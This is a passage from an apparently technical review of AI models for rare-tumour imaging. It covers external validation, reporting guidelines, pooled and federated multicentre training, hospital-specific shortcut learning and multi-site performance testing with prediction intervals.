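### Comparison with lung and breast cancer

External tests are also scarce for lung cancer, a common disease. Arun and colleagues found 239 papers describing pathology models for diagnosing it, and only about 10% reported an external test. That is half the share in the sarcoma review, although the two teams searched and counted differently. Rarity is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the shortage, and habits and incentives in the field must explain part of it.

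Rarity has a clearer effect on test size. Of the 22 external lung studies that Arun and colleagues examined, 19 stated a sample size, with a median of 340 samples. The median for the 20 sarcoma papers was 62 patients. The comparison is imperfect because one patient can contribute several samples, but the gap is wide. Tests can be much larger for breast cancer. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), eight of 13 studies had external cohorts, which totalled 12,680 patients, an average of nearly 1,600 per study.

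The lung studies had methodological weaknesses despite their size. Arun and colleagues rated 86% at high risk of bias in participant selection, and only one study collected its cases prospectively. About 90% did not report the proportions of subtypes and stages, so readers cannot tell whether a change in case mix affected the scores.

### Limitations in single studies

Researchers studying rare tumours often acknowledge that they lack multicentre data and an external test set. In *Deep Learning-Assisted Detection and Classification of Thymoma Tumors in CT Scans*, Kılıç, Bıyıklı and colleagues (2025) used scans of 78 patients with thymoma and 120 healthy people from one Turkish hospital. They said the rarity of the disease prevented them from assembling a multicentre cohort or obtaining an external test set.

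The reported accuracy of 97% is for single images, each built from three neighbouring CT slices. The dataset held 10,383 images from healthy people and only 438 from patients with thymoma, so a model that labelled every image healthy would have been 96% accurate. Across the five rounds of cross-validation, the model recognised about 61% of the thymoma images.

Results for whole scans are more useful to a doctor. The team labelled a scan as thymoma if the model flagged any image in it. By this rule, the model found 75 of the 78 patients with thymoma but also flagged 34 of the 120 healthy people, for an accuracy of 81%. The study included no patients with cysts, lymphoma or other masses in the same place, which doctors have to distinguish from thymoma.

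Rarity makes an external test for these tumours difficult, but not impossible. Takemura and colleagues obtained scans of mediastinal tumours from 136 hospitals because a national referral centre had already received them. A regional hospital has no such archive and would need partners.

Data from elsewhere may also use different diagnostic categories. In *Bone-CNN*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and Zakirov (2026) trained a network to sort X-rays into nine types of bone tumour. They used 884 X-rays from three centres in China, and the model was 96.5% accurate on its test set. They write that they could not test it on patients from an independent hospital because no public dataset had the same nine diagnoses.

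A team in this position can still run a partial test by merging its categories. In the list by Spaanderman and colleagues, one model sorts bone tumours on X-rays into benign, intermediate and malignant, and its developers tested it on 291 patients from two outside centres. Developers of a nine-type model could get the same three categories by adding up its probabilities for the types in each group. The merged test would not show whether the model can tell one malignant type from another.

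*Bone-CNN* nevertheless has a section headed "External Validation". Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues took 1,530 upper-arm X-rays, labelled normal or abnormal, from a public collection called MURA. They split these images into new training, tuning and test sets and reached 98% accuracy on the 153 test images. This shows that the network design can learn a second task, but it does not test the tumour classifier. A reviewer who relied on section headings would wrongly record it as an external test.

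The main result is also in doubt. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues enlarged their collection from 884 to 6,631 images by adding altered copies, such as rotated or flipped versions. They state that the test set contains no altered copies, but their table lists 665 test images drawn from the 6,631. That is about a tenth of the enlarged collection, whereas a tenth of the original 884 would be only about 88. If the table is right, versions of the same X-ray probably ended up in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the accuracy in the same way as oversampling before a split.

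### What the published record may hide

A team whose model fails at another hospital can leave out the external test or not publish at all. Reviewers can't count these failures directly, but positive results are suspiciously common. Pozzi and colleagues cite a review of radiomics for glioma in which 26 of 27 studies reported a positive effect. They also cite evidence, mostly from psychology, that only 44% of studies accepted by journals before the results were known had positive findings, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. If imaging research has a similar bias, the true loss on outside data is larger than Yu and colleagues measured. Their review lists publication bias as a limitation.

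Published papers also seldom show when a team chose its external cohort. Only 2.8% of the 325 sarcoma studies gave a registration number, and 12.3% stated where to find the full protocol. A team could have tested its model at three outside hospitals and reported only the best result, and readers could not tell from the paper.

An "external" set can also include patients from the hospital that developed the model. One of the 20 top-scoring papers, on sarcomas at the back of the abdomen, had an external set of 89 patients from eight centres, one of which had developed the model.

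Reusing public datasets makes the evidence look broader than it is. Spaanderman and colleagues found only two open collections for soft-tissue and bone tumours, with 51 and 564 patients. Twenty-three studies relied on them. If several teams test their models on the same 51 patients, an unusual feature of those patients affects every result, so the results are not independent. The same can happen with common cancers, since at least eight of the 22 lung studies used slides from TCGA, the public collection described earlier.

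Most other data remain private. Of the 325 sarcoma studies, five made their data available and 82 offered to share them on request. Spaanderman and colleagues cite a study of such offers in which 14% of researchers replied to a request and 6.8% supplied the data. Independent groups therefore have few chances to repeat a test or run one that the original team left out.

### Checklists and their effect on practice

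Several groups have written checklists to make these weaknesses visible. The main ones are reporting guidelines, which authors use to decide what to include in a paper, and appraisal tools, which reviewers use to judge how far to trust a finished study.

| Tool | Kind | Data sources | External testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM 2024 | Reporting guideline for AI in medical imaging | Origin of the data; whether the training and test sets are separate by image, patient or hospital | Whether the team tested the model on external data |
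| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting guideline for prediction models | Sources of the development and evaluation data; number and location of centres; reasons for the sample size | Differences between the development and evaluation data |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy | How the researchers selected patients and images | Origin of the test data and their separation from the training data |
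| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraisal tool for prediction models | Whether the data sources and selection of patients were suitable | Separate judgements on how the team built and how it evaluated the model |
| METRICS | Quality score for radiomics | Whether the patients are representative and come from several centres | Credit for an external test |

Under the reporting guidelines, authors should disclose what they did, so a paper with no external test can comply fully by making that clear. The same paper would lose marks under METRICS. *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for METRICS (METRICS-E3)* (Kocak, Ammirabile and colleagues, 2025) explains the METRICS items one by one.

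The review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases for guidance published between 2015 and October 2025.

Few authors seem to use the checklists. Among the 116 radiomics studies from 2023, Zhong and colleagues found four that cited TRIPOD, three that cited STARD and one that cited CLAIM. Two of the 18 chondrosarcoma studies followed a guideline for radiomics or machine learning. Pozzi and colleagues found a completed checklist or quality score in seven of the 117 radiomics papers they sampled. Authors may also overrate their own adherence. Those who used CLEAR, a radiomics checklist, rated their adherence at 91%, but experts rated it at 66%.

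The CLAIM and FUTURE-AI scores of the sarcoma studies rose slightly with the year of publication. Radiomics Quality Scores rose steadily across the 1,574 publications, although the median was still only 31% of the maximum. Barry, Kendrick and colleagues (2025) pooled 3,258 Radiomics Quality Score assessments in *Evaluating the impact of the Radiomics Quality Score*, and Pozzi and colleagues report that only 7.2% of them reached half the maximum. The checklists may not have caused the improvement, because journals, software and datasets also changed over the same years.

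There is little direct evidence that reporting guidelines affect study quality. Zhong and colleagues found no association between using a reporting guideline and having an adequate training set, but so few of their studies had enough training patients that the analysis could easily have missed a real one. The newest tools are even harder to judge because the searches for the sarcoma, chondrosarcoma and lung reviews all ended in 2024, only months after TRIPOD+AI and the updated CLAIM appeared and before PROBAST+AI and STARD-AI were published.

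Some recent papers on rare tumours do follow the guidelines closely. *PNET-PRISM* (2026) describes a model that grades neuroendocrine tumours of the pancreas on CT. The researchers followed TRIPOD, CLEAR and CLAIM 2024 in their reporting and included 780 consecutive patients from two institutions, far more than most studies in the reviews above. They also state that every patient had surgery and a confirmed diagnosis, which lets readers see that the results may not apply to patients whose doctors monitor a small tumour instead of removing it.

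## Multicentre datasets, pooled or federated

Researchers who cannot find enough patients at one hospital can use cases from several. In central pooling, they copy all the images to one place. In federated learning, the images stay where they are and the hospitals exchange only versions of the model. With either method, the model can learn differences between hospitals instead of signs of disease.

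### What other hospitals add

The most obvious gain from using several hospitals is time. A hospital with 15 new cases a year needs more than nine years to collect 139 patients, whereas ten such hospitals together need about eleven months. They also see more of the uncommon subtypes, which were scarce even in the 25-year Leiden collection of salivary gland tumours.

Adding hospitals also brings in different scanners and settings. Sarma, Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing*, measured the benefit of federated learning on a common task, outlining the prostate on MRI. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI), the State University of New York (SUNY) and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) each supplied 100 patients, 80 for training and 20 for testing. They deliberately did not standardise their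 scans or outlines. Each centre trained a model on its own patients, and then all three trained one together by federated learning. The table shows the average Dice scores.

| Training data | NCI test | SUNY test | UCLA test | 343 scans from a public collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI only | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.720 | 0.872 |
| SUNY only | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.838 |
| UCLA only | 0.777 | 0.575 | 0.883 | 0.812 |
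| All three, federated | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.889 |

The UCLA model scored 0.88 on UCLA's patients but 0.58 on SUNY's. The shared model came within 0.03 of the best score in every column and did best on the public collection. It was no better than SUNY's own model on SUNY's patients, so a hospital that wants a model only for itself may gain little from joining. The shared model was also trained on 240 patients instead of 80, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more patients from that of more variety.

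### Pooling images in one place

Before images can be pooled centrally, an ethics committee has to approve their use, and the hospitals have to agree on who may hold them and for what purpose. Sarma and colleagues estimate that pooling would have required a complex four-way contract between the three institutions and their industrial partner, NVIDIA. Takemura and colleagues could start more easily because the cancer centre in Tokyo already held the scans from the 136 hospitals. Its own ethics board approved the study, waived individual consent and let patients opt out.

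Next, the hospitals remove anything that identifies a patient. Medical image files contain details such as names and dates, which are discarded when the files are converted to a simpler format. A head scan can still identify someone because software can reconstruct the face from it, so in the glioblastoma study Pati and colleagues removed everything except the brain. Many projects replace names with codes that the hospital can reverse to add a biopsy result or a date of death later.

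The hospitals then need common labels, usually set out in a written protocol that shows example images and lists frequent mistakes. Even so, the same label can rest on different evidence for different patients. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain tumour dataset in which tissue tests confirmed the gliomas, except in patients from sub-Saharan Africa, whom radiologists diagnosed from scans.

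Central review catches errors that a protocol cannot prevent. For the gliomas in that collection, 60 neuroradiologists drew the outlines, and one of two senior colleagues checked each case and sent it back until it was acceptable. Reviewing the diagnosis itself is even more important for rare cancers, since a specialist changed 31% of the provisional sarcoma diagnoses in the Greek study described earlier.

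Finally, the team checks for unusable and duplicate cases. Takemura and colleagues started with 858 patients and excluded 147 (17%) for reasons such as poor image quality. Duplicates are a particular risk with rare diseases because doctors refer patients from one hospital to another, and both hospitals may contribute the same patient. That patient could then end up in both the training and test sets. A team that holds all the images can search for duplicates, but this is much harder when each hospital can see only its own patients.

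### How federated learning works

In federated learning, a central server coordinates the hospitals, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, often for a single pass through the data.
3. Each hospital sends the changed weights back, but no images or diagnoses.
4. The server averages the weights and sends out the result as the starting point for the next round.

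The glioblastoma study ran for 73 rounds, and the model hardly changed after the 42nd. The usual averaging rule, known as federated averaging, gives each hospital influence in proportion to its number of training patients. If hospital k has n_k patients, all K hospitals together have N, and w_k is the value of some weight after training at hospital k, then

new weight = (n₁/N) × w₁ + (n₂/N) × w₂ + … + (n_K/N) × w_K

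The server applies the formula to every weight in the network. In a simple case, it gives exactly the same result as pooling. Suppose each hospital starts from weight w and takes one training step using all its patients at once. The step is η × g_k, where g_k is the average gradient (the direction and size of the change each patient's error calls for) and η is the step length. The server's average is then

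w − η × [(n₁/N) × g₁ + … + (n_K/N) × g_K]

The term in brackets is the average gradient over all N patients, which is what pooled training would use. In practice, each hospital takes many small steps before the server averages the models, and the models drift apart, especially if the hospitals' patients differ.

Federated training can do worse than pooling, but it sometimes does better. In *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, Denissen, Laton and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate people's age from brain MRI at centres in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague. The average error was 6.1 years with federated learning and 7.0 with pooled data. Chance or the training settings probably explain the difference, since there is no obvious reason why keeping images at their own centres would improve a model.

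Federated learning does not protect privacy completely. An attacker may be able to reconstruct some training data from the weights, and a hospital with four patients sends an update that depends only on those four. Hospitals can add random noise to their updates, but this can make the model less accurate. Pati and colleagues encrypted the traffic and averaged the updates inside secure hardware, which they considered enough because the participating hospitals trusted one another.

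### Small hospitals and rare subtypes

Suppose one hospital has 400 patients and another has ten. If federated training averages their models in proportion to patient numbers, the smaller hospital gets 10/410, or about 2.4%, of the influence. If training moves a weight to 0.52 at the large hospital and 0.90 at the small one, the average is (400 × 0.52 + 10 × 0.90)/410 = 0.53, so the small hospital's patients hardly affect the model.

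If one hospital contributes ten patients and the others contribute 400, the ten have little influence on the model. This is harmless if they resemble the 400, but if they are the only ones with a rare subtype, the model will mostly learn to recognise the others. Pooling does not remove the problem, since the ten would still make up only 2.4% of the dataset. However, a team with pooled data can see the imbalance and show the model those ten cases more often. In a federation, the coordinators know about it only if hospitals report how many patients of each subtype they have.

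Giving both hospitals equal influence would move the weight to 0.71, but chance features of ten patients would then count as much as the evidence from 400. Some federations use the median of the hospitals' values instead of the average. This limits the effect of faulty data from one hospital, but it can also remove the influence of a hospital whose patients are unusual.

Real federations are often this unequal. In the collection that Tang and colleagues describe, 26 hospitals supply between four and 542 training cases each, and 19 of them supply fewer than 50. Denissen and colleagues trained a model to predict a cognitive test score in people with multiple sclerosis, using 96 scans from Brussels, 756 from Greifswald and 2,424 from Prague. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.50 in Prague, 0.40 in Greifswald and 0.25 in Brussels, which had 3% of the scans. But the Brussels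 test set had only about 20 scans, so the low figure may be partly due to chance.

### The glioblastoma federation

Pati and colleagues enlarged their federation in stages, which makes it possible to compare models trained on different amounts of data.

| Stage | Hospitals | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on public data | 16 | 231 |
| Preliminary federation | 35 | 2,471 |
| Full federation | 71 | 6,314 |

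The last row includes the six hospitals, with 590 patients, that the researchers kept for testing. The other 65 hospitals had 5,724 patients, and each held back a fifth of its cases, which left about 4,600 for training the final model.

The next table compares the final model with the starting model. The gains are relative, so a 33% improvement raises a Dice score of 0.62 to about 0.82.

| Tumour region | Dice score of starting model, held-back cases | Gain, held-back cases | Gain, six unseen hospitals |
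|---|---|---|---|
| Part that lights up with contrast dye | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Core that surgeons aim to remove | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Full extent | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The gains at the unseen hospitals are the better guide to performance elsewhere, and for two of the three regions they were smaller. The test was strong, but the researchers chose the six hospitals because these were expected to join late, not at random, and 362 of the 590 patients came from a single clinical trial, whose participants may not be typical. The researchers also compared ten candidate versions of the final model on some of these patients. The two kinds of candidate differed by less than 3%, so the choice can have inflated the results only slightly.

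On 154 patients from the unseen hospitals, the preliminary model was far better than the starting model. The final model was trained on more than twice as many cases as the preliminary one but was not significantly better. Pati and colleagues note that the preliminary model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between experts, which left little room for measurable progress. A small gain could also have gone undetected with 154 patients.

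A further comparison suggests that data from many hospitals are not always necessary. The researchers trained separate models at the four largest hospitals, each with more than 200 cases, and averaged their outputs. The result was not significantly different from that of the full federation, though the four hospitals held only about a third of the data. However, these were specialist centres, and their models started from the public model, which had already been trained on data from 16 hospitals. For a rarer tumour, there may not be four hospitals with 200 cases each.

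Site 48, the hospital with faulty outlines, had 46 cases, less than 1% of the total. Its errors did not visibly harm the shared model, but the researchers found the problem only after training, when they noticed the low scores there. They do not know how much better the model would have been without those cases. Neural networks can tolerate some bad labels. In a blind comparison cited by Pati and colleagues, neuroradiologists on average preferred the outlines from a model trained on 641 glioblastomas to those made by the technicians who had labelled such cases. But if a hospital like Site 48 had held most of the examples of a rare subtype, its errors could have determined how the model handled that subtype.

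### Other federations of uncommon tumours

CAIMEN, a Chinese system for mediastinal tumours on chest CT, is much larger than the Japanese project of Takemura and colleagues. Its developers used federated learning and gathered 7,825 cases and 796 scans of people without a tumour from 24 centres. They tested the system on 1,216 cases from five outside centres and on 11,162 cases from routine practice.

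In the external tests, CAIMEN detected tumours with an AUC of 0.973 (95% interval 0.969 to 0.977), and its outlines had an average Dice score of 0.77. It was much weaker at identifying the tumour type, ranking the right one first in 52% of cases and in its top three in 80%. Thousands of cases were enough to detect a tumour, but not to reliably tell apart a varied group of tumours that can look alike on CT.

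Doctors also find this difficult. On 60 cases, 46 clinicians chose the right type 34.5% of the time without help and 41.1% of the time with CAIMEN. The published improvement of 19.1% is relative, and the absolute gain is less than seven percentage points. CAIMEN alone got 50% of these cases right, but the interval is wide (38% to 63%) because there were so few cases.

In *Relay learning*, which used data from eight of the CAIMEN hospitals, each hospital found its patients by searching a decade of radiology reports for phrases such as "mediastinal mass". Six radiologists at each hospital then outlined the tumours. Searching reports takes few resources and needs no disease registry, but it finds only tumours that a radiologist has already reported. The test on routine cases was therefore valuable, and in it CAIMEN found 13 tumours that doctors had missed.

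Bhalla, Dueñas Gaviria and colleagues (2026), in *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, took on a harder task, training models to predict from a CT scan whether pancreatic cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Pancreatic cancer is not rare, but the dataset of 546 patients from Berlin, Bonn and Göttingen was the size that many rare-cancer teams can hope for. They started from a foundation model pretrained on 148,000 CT scans and compared ways of adapting it. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is no better than labelling every patient the same way.

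| Training method | All test patients | Berlin | Göttingen | Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Bhalla and colleagues' federated method | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Pooled data | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

None of these models is close to clinical use, and the scores are uncertain. Judging from the published percentages, the test set had 108 patients, 74 with lymph node spread and 34 without. The gap between the new federated method and pooling is equivalent to one more correct answer among those 34. In Berlin, the new method correctly classified two of ten patients without spread. All the test patients came from the three hospitals that supplied the training data, so the models could perform even worse at a fourth hospital.

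Federated averaging classified almost everyone as having spread. The paper reports its specificity as 9%, but the paper's other figures and results by hospital show that it correctly classified only one of the 34 patients without spread, or 3%. FedBN and FedALA, two more elaborate federated methods, also failed. FedBN, which lets each hospital keep some of its own weights, classified most patients as having no spread, including nearly all of those who had it. FedALA, which adapts the shared model at each hospital, classified nearly all patients as having spread.

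Bhalla and colleagues' own method reduces a hospital's influence if its mix of diagnoses is uneven or if the last layer of its model has moved away from the shared one. As published, the formula subtracts these penalties from the hospital's number of training patients, which ranged from about 114 to 142. The first penalty is always less than a tenth of a patient. The second cannot exceed 20 patients and should normally be close to zero, because every hospital starts each round from the same model. Unless the software used each hospital's share of the patients instead of the number, the influence of each hospital would barely differ from federated averaging, and chance differences between training runs could explain much of the improvement.

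Federated studies of childhood tumours have reported better results. *An international study presenting a federated learning AI platform* describes FL-PedBrain, a system for tumours in the lower back part of the brain. The researchers chose these tumours because even specialist hospitals have few cases. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology*, FL-PedBrain classified and outlined tumours across 19 institutions about as well as a model trained on pooled data.

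Hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg trained a federated model to outline the healthy organs that radiotherapy should spare in children with kidney tumours or neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) reports how often this model and each hospital's own model marked a kidney that surgeons had already removed. Heidelberg's model did so ten times, Utrecht's three times and the federated model twice. However, the federated model failed badly on some left kidneys, and no third hospital has tested it.

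Many other studies only simulate a federation. The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* lists four studies of outlining the pancreas or its tumours, and three of them used only public datasets, which the researchers could have pooled. Such studies can compare averaging rules, but they avoid most of the problems of persuading hospitals to take part and checking data that nobody outside the hospital can see.

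### When a model recognises the hospital

Pooling data from several hospitals can inflate a model's measured accuracy when the disease is much more common at some of them than at others. Suppose a referral centre contributes 90 patients with a rare tumour and ten without it, while a general hospital contributes ten with the tumour and 90 without. A model that ignores the tissue and reports a tumour in every patient from the referral centre and in none from the general hospital will be right for 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%. If the team splits the pooled patients at random, the test set will have much the same pattern, and the model will score about 90% there too. At a third hospital, it would be unable to tell patients with the tumour from those without it.

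Networks can do this because each hospital leaves traces in its images, as *Biased data, biased AI* showed for tissue slides. Howard and colleagues examined these traces more closely in TCGA slides of six cancers. Their networks identified the contributing hospital with an average AUC between 0.96 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. After colour correction, the average was still above 0.85 for every cancer and every method. A model given only clinical details, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.62, so most of the information about the hospital was in the images.

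They then produced the effect artificially, using breast cancer slides from 69 patients at a single hospital. They treated 23 of the patients as if they came from elsewhere and added a staining flaw to their slides. The network distinguished these 23 from the rest perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and the most effective colour correction lowered the AUC only to 0.93.

Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, such as gene mutations and stage. They tested each network twice, once with each hospital's patients split between the training and test sets and once with all of a hospital's patients in the same set. Keeping hospitals separate lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average and by as much as 0.291. Of the 56 characteristics that the networks could predict when hospitals were mixed, 51 had lower scores when hospitals were separate, and 20 were no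 longer predictable.

Splitting by hospital is therefore the basic remedy, but it can produce unbalanced groups, with most of the patients who have a particular mutation in one group. Howard and colleagues use an optimisation program that tries to assign whole hospitals to groups so that each group has a similar share of patients with a given characteristic. For 32 of the 58 characteristics, the groups were as well balanced as with an ordinary split. Seven had serious imbalances, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed patients. A rare-cancer dataset from four or five hospitals will often have the same problem.

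Splitting by hospital exposes a shortcut but does not stop the model from learning it. It also works poorly when each hospital has only one diagnosis. In Tang and colleagues' collection, 16 of the 26 hospitals supplied only gliomas and two only meningiomas, another kind of brain tumour. A test at a glioma-only hospital can show how many gliomas a model recognises, but not how often it mistakes meningiomas for gliomas. If all the tumours in a dataset come from one hospital and all the controls from others, no split can separate the effect of the disease from that of the hospital.

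Federated learning does not solve this either. A hospital that has only glioma cases can reduce its training error by making the model answer "glioma" every time, and the server then averages this bias into the shared model.

The better solution is to collect both groups at each hospital. A referral centre usually has suitable controls among the patients sent there with a suspected tumour who turned out to have something else. They are a more realistic comparison than healthy people because doctors find them hard to diagnose. Before training, a team can calculate how often guessing the diagnosis from the hospital alone would be right. In the example of 200 patients, it would be right 90% of the time, so a score of 91% on a random split is almost no evidence that a network can recognise the tumour.

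### Shared collections and obstacles in 2026

One of the more developed international collections, described by Tang and colleagues, covers more than 3,500 patients with brain tumours (gliomas or meningiomas) from North America, Europe, Asia and Africa. It will supply the data for a 2027 competition that grew out of the glioblastoma federation. Each training case has an anonymous hospital code, so other teams can split the data by hospital. The test cases remain hidden.

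A federated study does not normally leave behind a dataset that others can reuse. Pati and colleagues released their trained models, but the only public patient data come from the 231 patients used for the starting model. They gathered 332 of the test cases in one place, but most scans never left their hospitals, so anyone who wants to study a different question has to assemble the federation again.

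FAIrPaCT, a German network that aims to predict how well pancreatic cancer treatments will work, shows how much preparation even three hospitals need. *A Federated Artificial Intelligence Framework for Optimizing Pancreatic Cancer Treatment* (Hauschild, Aleyasin and colleagues, 2026) lists 517 images of stained tissue from Göttingen, 183 from Marburg and 197 from Munich. Göttingen has data on a panel of 98 genes for 60 patients and Munich has data on 465 genes, but Marburg has none. The team wrote an algorithm that lets each hospital use only the parts of the shared model that match its data. The network has run its software at Marburg and is comparing basic statistics between the three hospitals.

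Much of the work at Göttingen was unrelated to AI. Its cancer records sit in a restricted part of the hospital network, so the team had to request servers and firewall changes. The record system's standard export functions were too limited, so the team queried the database directly. It then replaced names with codes and deleted free text that might identify someone. It also needed ethics approval for an unfamiliar kind of project. Hauschild and colleagues say they have dealt with these obstacles but expect adding many more hospitals to remain difficult.

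The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one reason for this caution. Denissen and colleagues write that it can complicate, discourage or block data sharing, though they put lack of trust first, since hospitals worry that others will misinterpret or misuse their data. Federated learning lowers the legal barrier. In the prostate study, each institution signed a two-way agreement with NVIDIA, and none needed a contract for transferring patient data. Federated learning still requires negotiation and local work, however. In the glioblastoma federation, information security officers at the participating hospitals interviewed the organisers, and someone at each hospital had to install software, prepare scans and follow the labelling protocol. Denissen and colleagues also mention the cost of suitable computers.

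Labels may be the harder problem for rare cancers. FAIrPaCT's developers could not look at the patient records while writing their software, so they relied on the coding system that German hospitals use to report to cancer registries. This gives all three hospitals the same categories but leaves out details that only one of them records. A registry code also repeats any error in the local diagnosis. In a federation, no specialist sees every slide, so the kind of mistakes that central review corrected in the Greek sarcoma patients would go into training. Hospitals could keep their images in place for training and still send slides of the rarest or most doubtful cases to a single panel of pathologists, but they would need an agreement to share those slides.

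## Testing one model in many hospitals

Hospitals that cannot share images can still test a model together. Each one runs the finished model on its own patients and sends back only the results. With enough hospitals, researchers can measure how much performance varies between them, which they cannot do by testing at a single outside hospital.

### Why the average is not a forecast

Suppose 25 large hospitals test the same model, each on enough patients that chance hardly affects its result. The average accuracy is 0.85, and the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.05. The standard error of the average is 0.05/√25 = 0.01, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.83 to 0.87.

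A hospital outside the test should not expect an accuracy in that range. The confidence interval describes the average hospital, and individual hospitals differ from the average. The range for the next hospital is a prediction interval, and *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* gives the usual formula:

average ± t × √(between-hospital variance + squared standard error of the average)

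The multiplier t is a little over 2 for 25 hospitals and larger for fewer, because a few hospitals give only a rough estimate of the variance. In the example, 2.07 × √(0.05² + 0.01²) is about 0.105, so a new hospital's accuracy may lie between about 0.75 and 0.95. Roughly one new hospital in six would have an accuracy below 0.80.

Testing at more hospitals narrows the confidence interval but has little effect on the prediction interval. With 400 hospitals, the average would be precise to within 0.005, but accuracy at the next hospital could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.95. With five hospitals, the formula gives a prediction interval of 0.68 to 1.02. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so researchers often calculate the interval on a transformed scale that rules out such values, but it is still very wide.

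A model that is accurate on average can still fail at particular sites. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a formula for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, the formula predicted 1.02 times as many clots as occurred. The prediction interval for this ratio was 0.38 to 2.72, so at a new site the formula could predict well under half the true number of clots or nearly three times the true number.

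The same paper covers QRISK2, a formula for the risk of heart disease and stroke, at 364 general practices. Its average C statistic, which is interpreted like an AUC, was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

A prediction interval applies only to hospitals like those in the test. If all 25 hospitals were cancer centres, the interval would not apply to a general hospital. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres. In that study, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models' AUCs were between 0.90 and 0.95 at the oncology centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 at the others.

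### Small hospitals blur the estimate

With few patients per hospital, chance adds to the differences between hospitals:

variance of measured accuracies ≈ real between-hospital variance + chance variance

When an accuracy of 0.85 is measured on 20 patients, chance alone gives it a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15/20) = 0.08. Even if the model worked equally well everywhere, the accuracies from 25 hospitals with 20 patients each would vary by more than the real differences in the example.

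Random-effects meta-analysis subtracts the variance expected by chance from the variance observed between hospitals. When chance accounts for most of the variation, the remainder is imprecise and can be zero even if the hospitals really differ. The mediastinal tumour study by Takemura and colleagues had this problem because most of its test hospitals supplied only one scan each.

Riley and colleagues recommend plotting each site's result against its size. If the sites differ only by chance, results from small sites scatter widely and those from large sites cluster around the average, forming a funnel. About 5% of sites will fall outside the funnel's 95% limits by chance, but those far below it are worth investigating.

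Another option is to pull each small hospital's estimate towards the average of all hospitals. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, such estimates for 19 centres varied less and had narrower confidence intervals than separate estimates. However, this can make a small hospital with a real problem look more normal than it is.

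Some researchers now report how much a model's performance varies between sites as well as its average. The guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the example of a study that tested models across 13 regions of the UK and published a confidence interval and a prediction interval. *Saga* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.849 for predicting cancer progression in leave-one-centre-out testing, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between centres.

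### The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge

In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) sent 41 AI models for glioblastoma to 32 institutions on six continents. The institutions ran the models on their own MRI scans, 2,625 in total, and returned the scores. Many of the institutions belonged to the glioblastoma federation described earlier, but 24 had supplied no training data.

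The models outlined the same three tumour regions as the federation's model. Their developers had trained them on a public collection of 1,251 cases from 23 sites. Thirty-six came from an earlier competition, and teams submitted the other five for this one. None of the five ranked above seventh, and only one of them used a method designed to cope with domain shift.

Average results were good. The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions, while agreement between experts averages about 0.83. But the reference outlines may have made the models look better than they were, because experts at the federation's hospitals made them by correcting outlines drawn by existing models. Those models were trained on the same public collection as the competing models, so the corrected outlines may have shared some of the competing models' tendencies.

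Some institutions had clearly lower scores, most often for the tumour core and the part that lights up with contrast dye. The best models scored about the same at any given institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. Finding out what was wrong at a weak site would therefore have helped it much more than switching to another top model.

The models also failed badly on some individual cases, both at hospitals that had supplied earlier cases for training and at hospitals that had not. Zenk and colleagues examined some of these failures and found that models had marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour, missed small spots of tumour separate from the main mass, and given unreliable estimates of the extent of dead tissue in the core.

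Researchers could seldom explain why a model did worse on a whole institution's cases, because the test data came with little information about scanners or patients, and privacy rules often kept the images at the hospitals. The low scores could have come from unusual tumours, different equipment or poor reference outlines.

The organisers could check the outlines for only 1,201 test cases from 16 institutions, less than half of all test cases. One organiser checked them and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), including empty outlines, duplicate scans and badly aligned images. Zenk and colleagues excluded these cases from the final analysis, which did not change the results significantly.

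A good model can help find such errors. Zenk and colleagues sorted the cases by the Dice score of an earlier competition's winning model, and the lowest-scoring fifth contained 54% of the cases with major errors. Reviewing only that fifth would have missed the other 46%.

Five institutions could run only some of the models, mainly because older models did not work with their graphics processors. The organisers left four institutions out of the ranking because averages are hard to compare when the models ran at different hospitals. Setting up the software took several weeks, even though each site had first run a reference model as a trial. Computing time was a smaller problem, since running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor.

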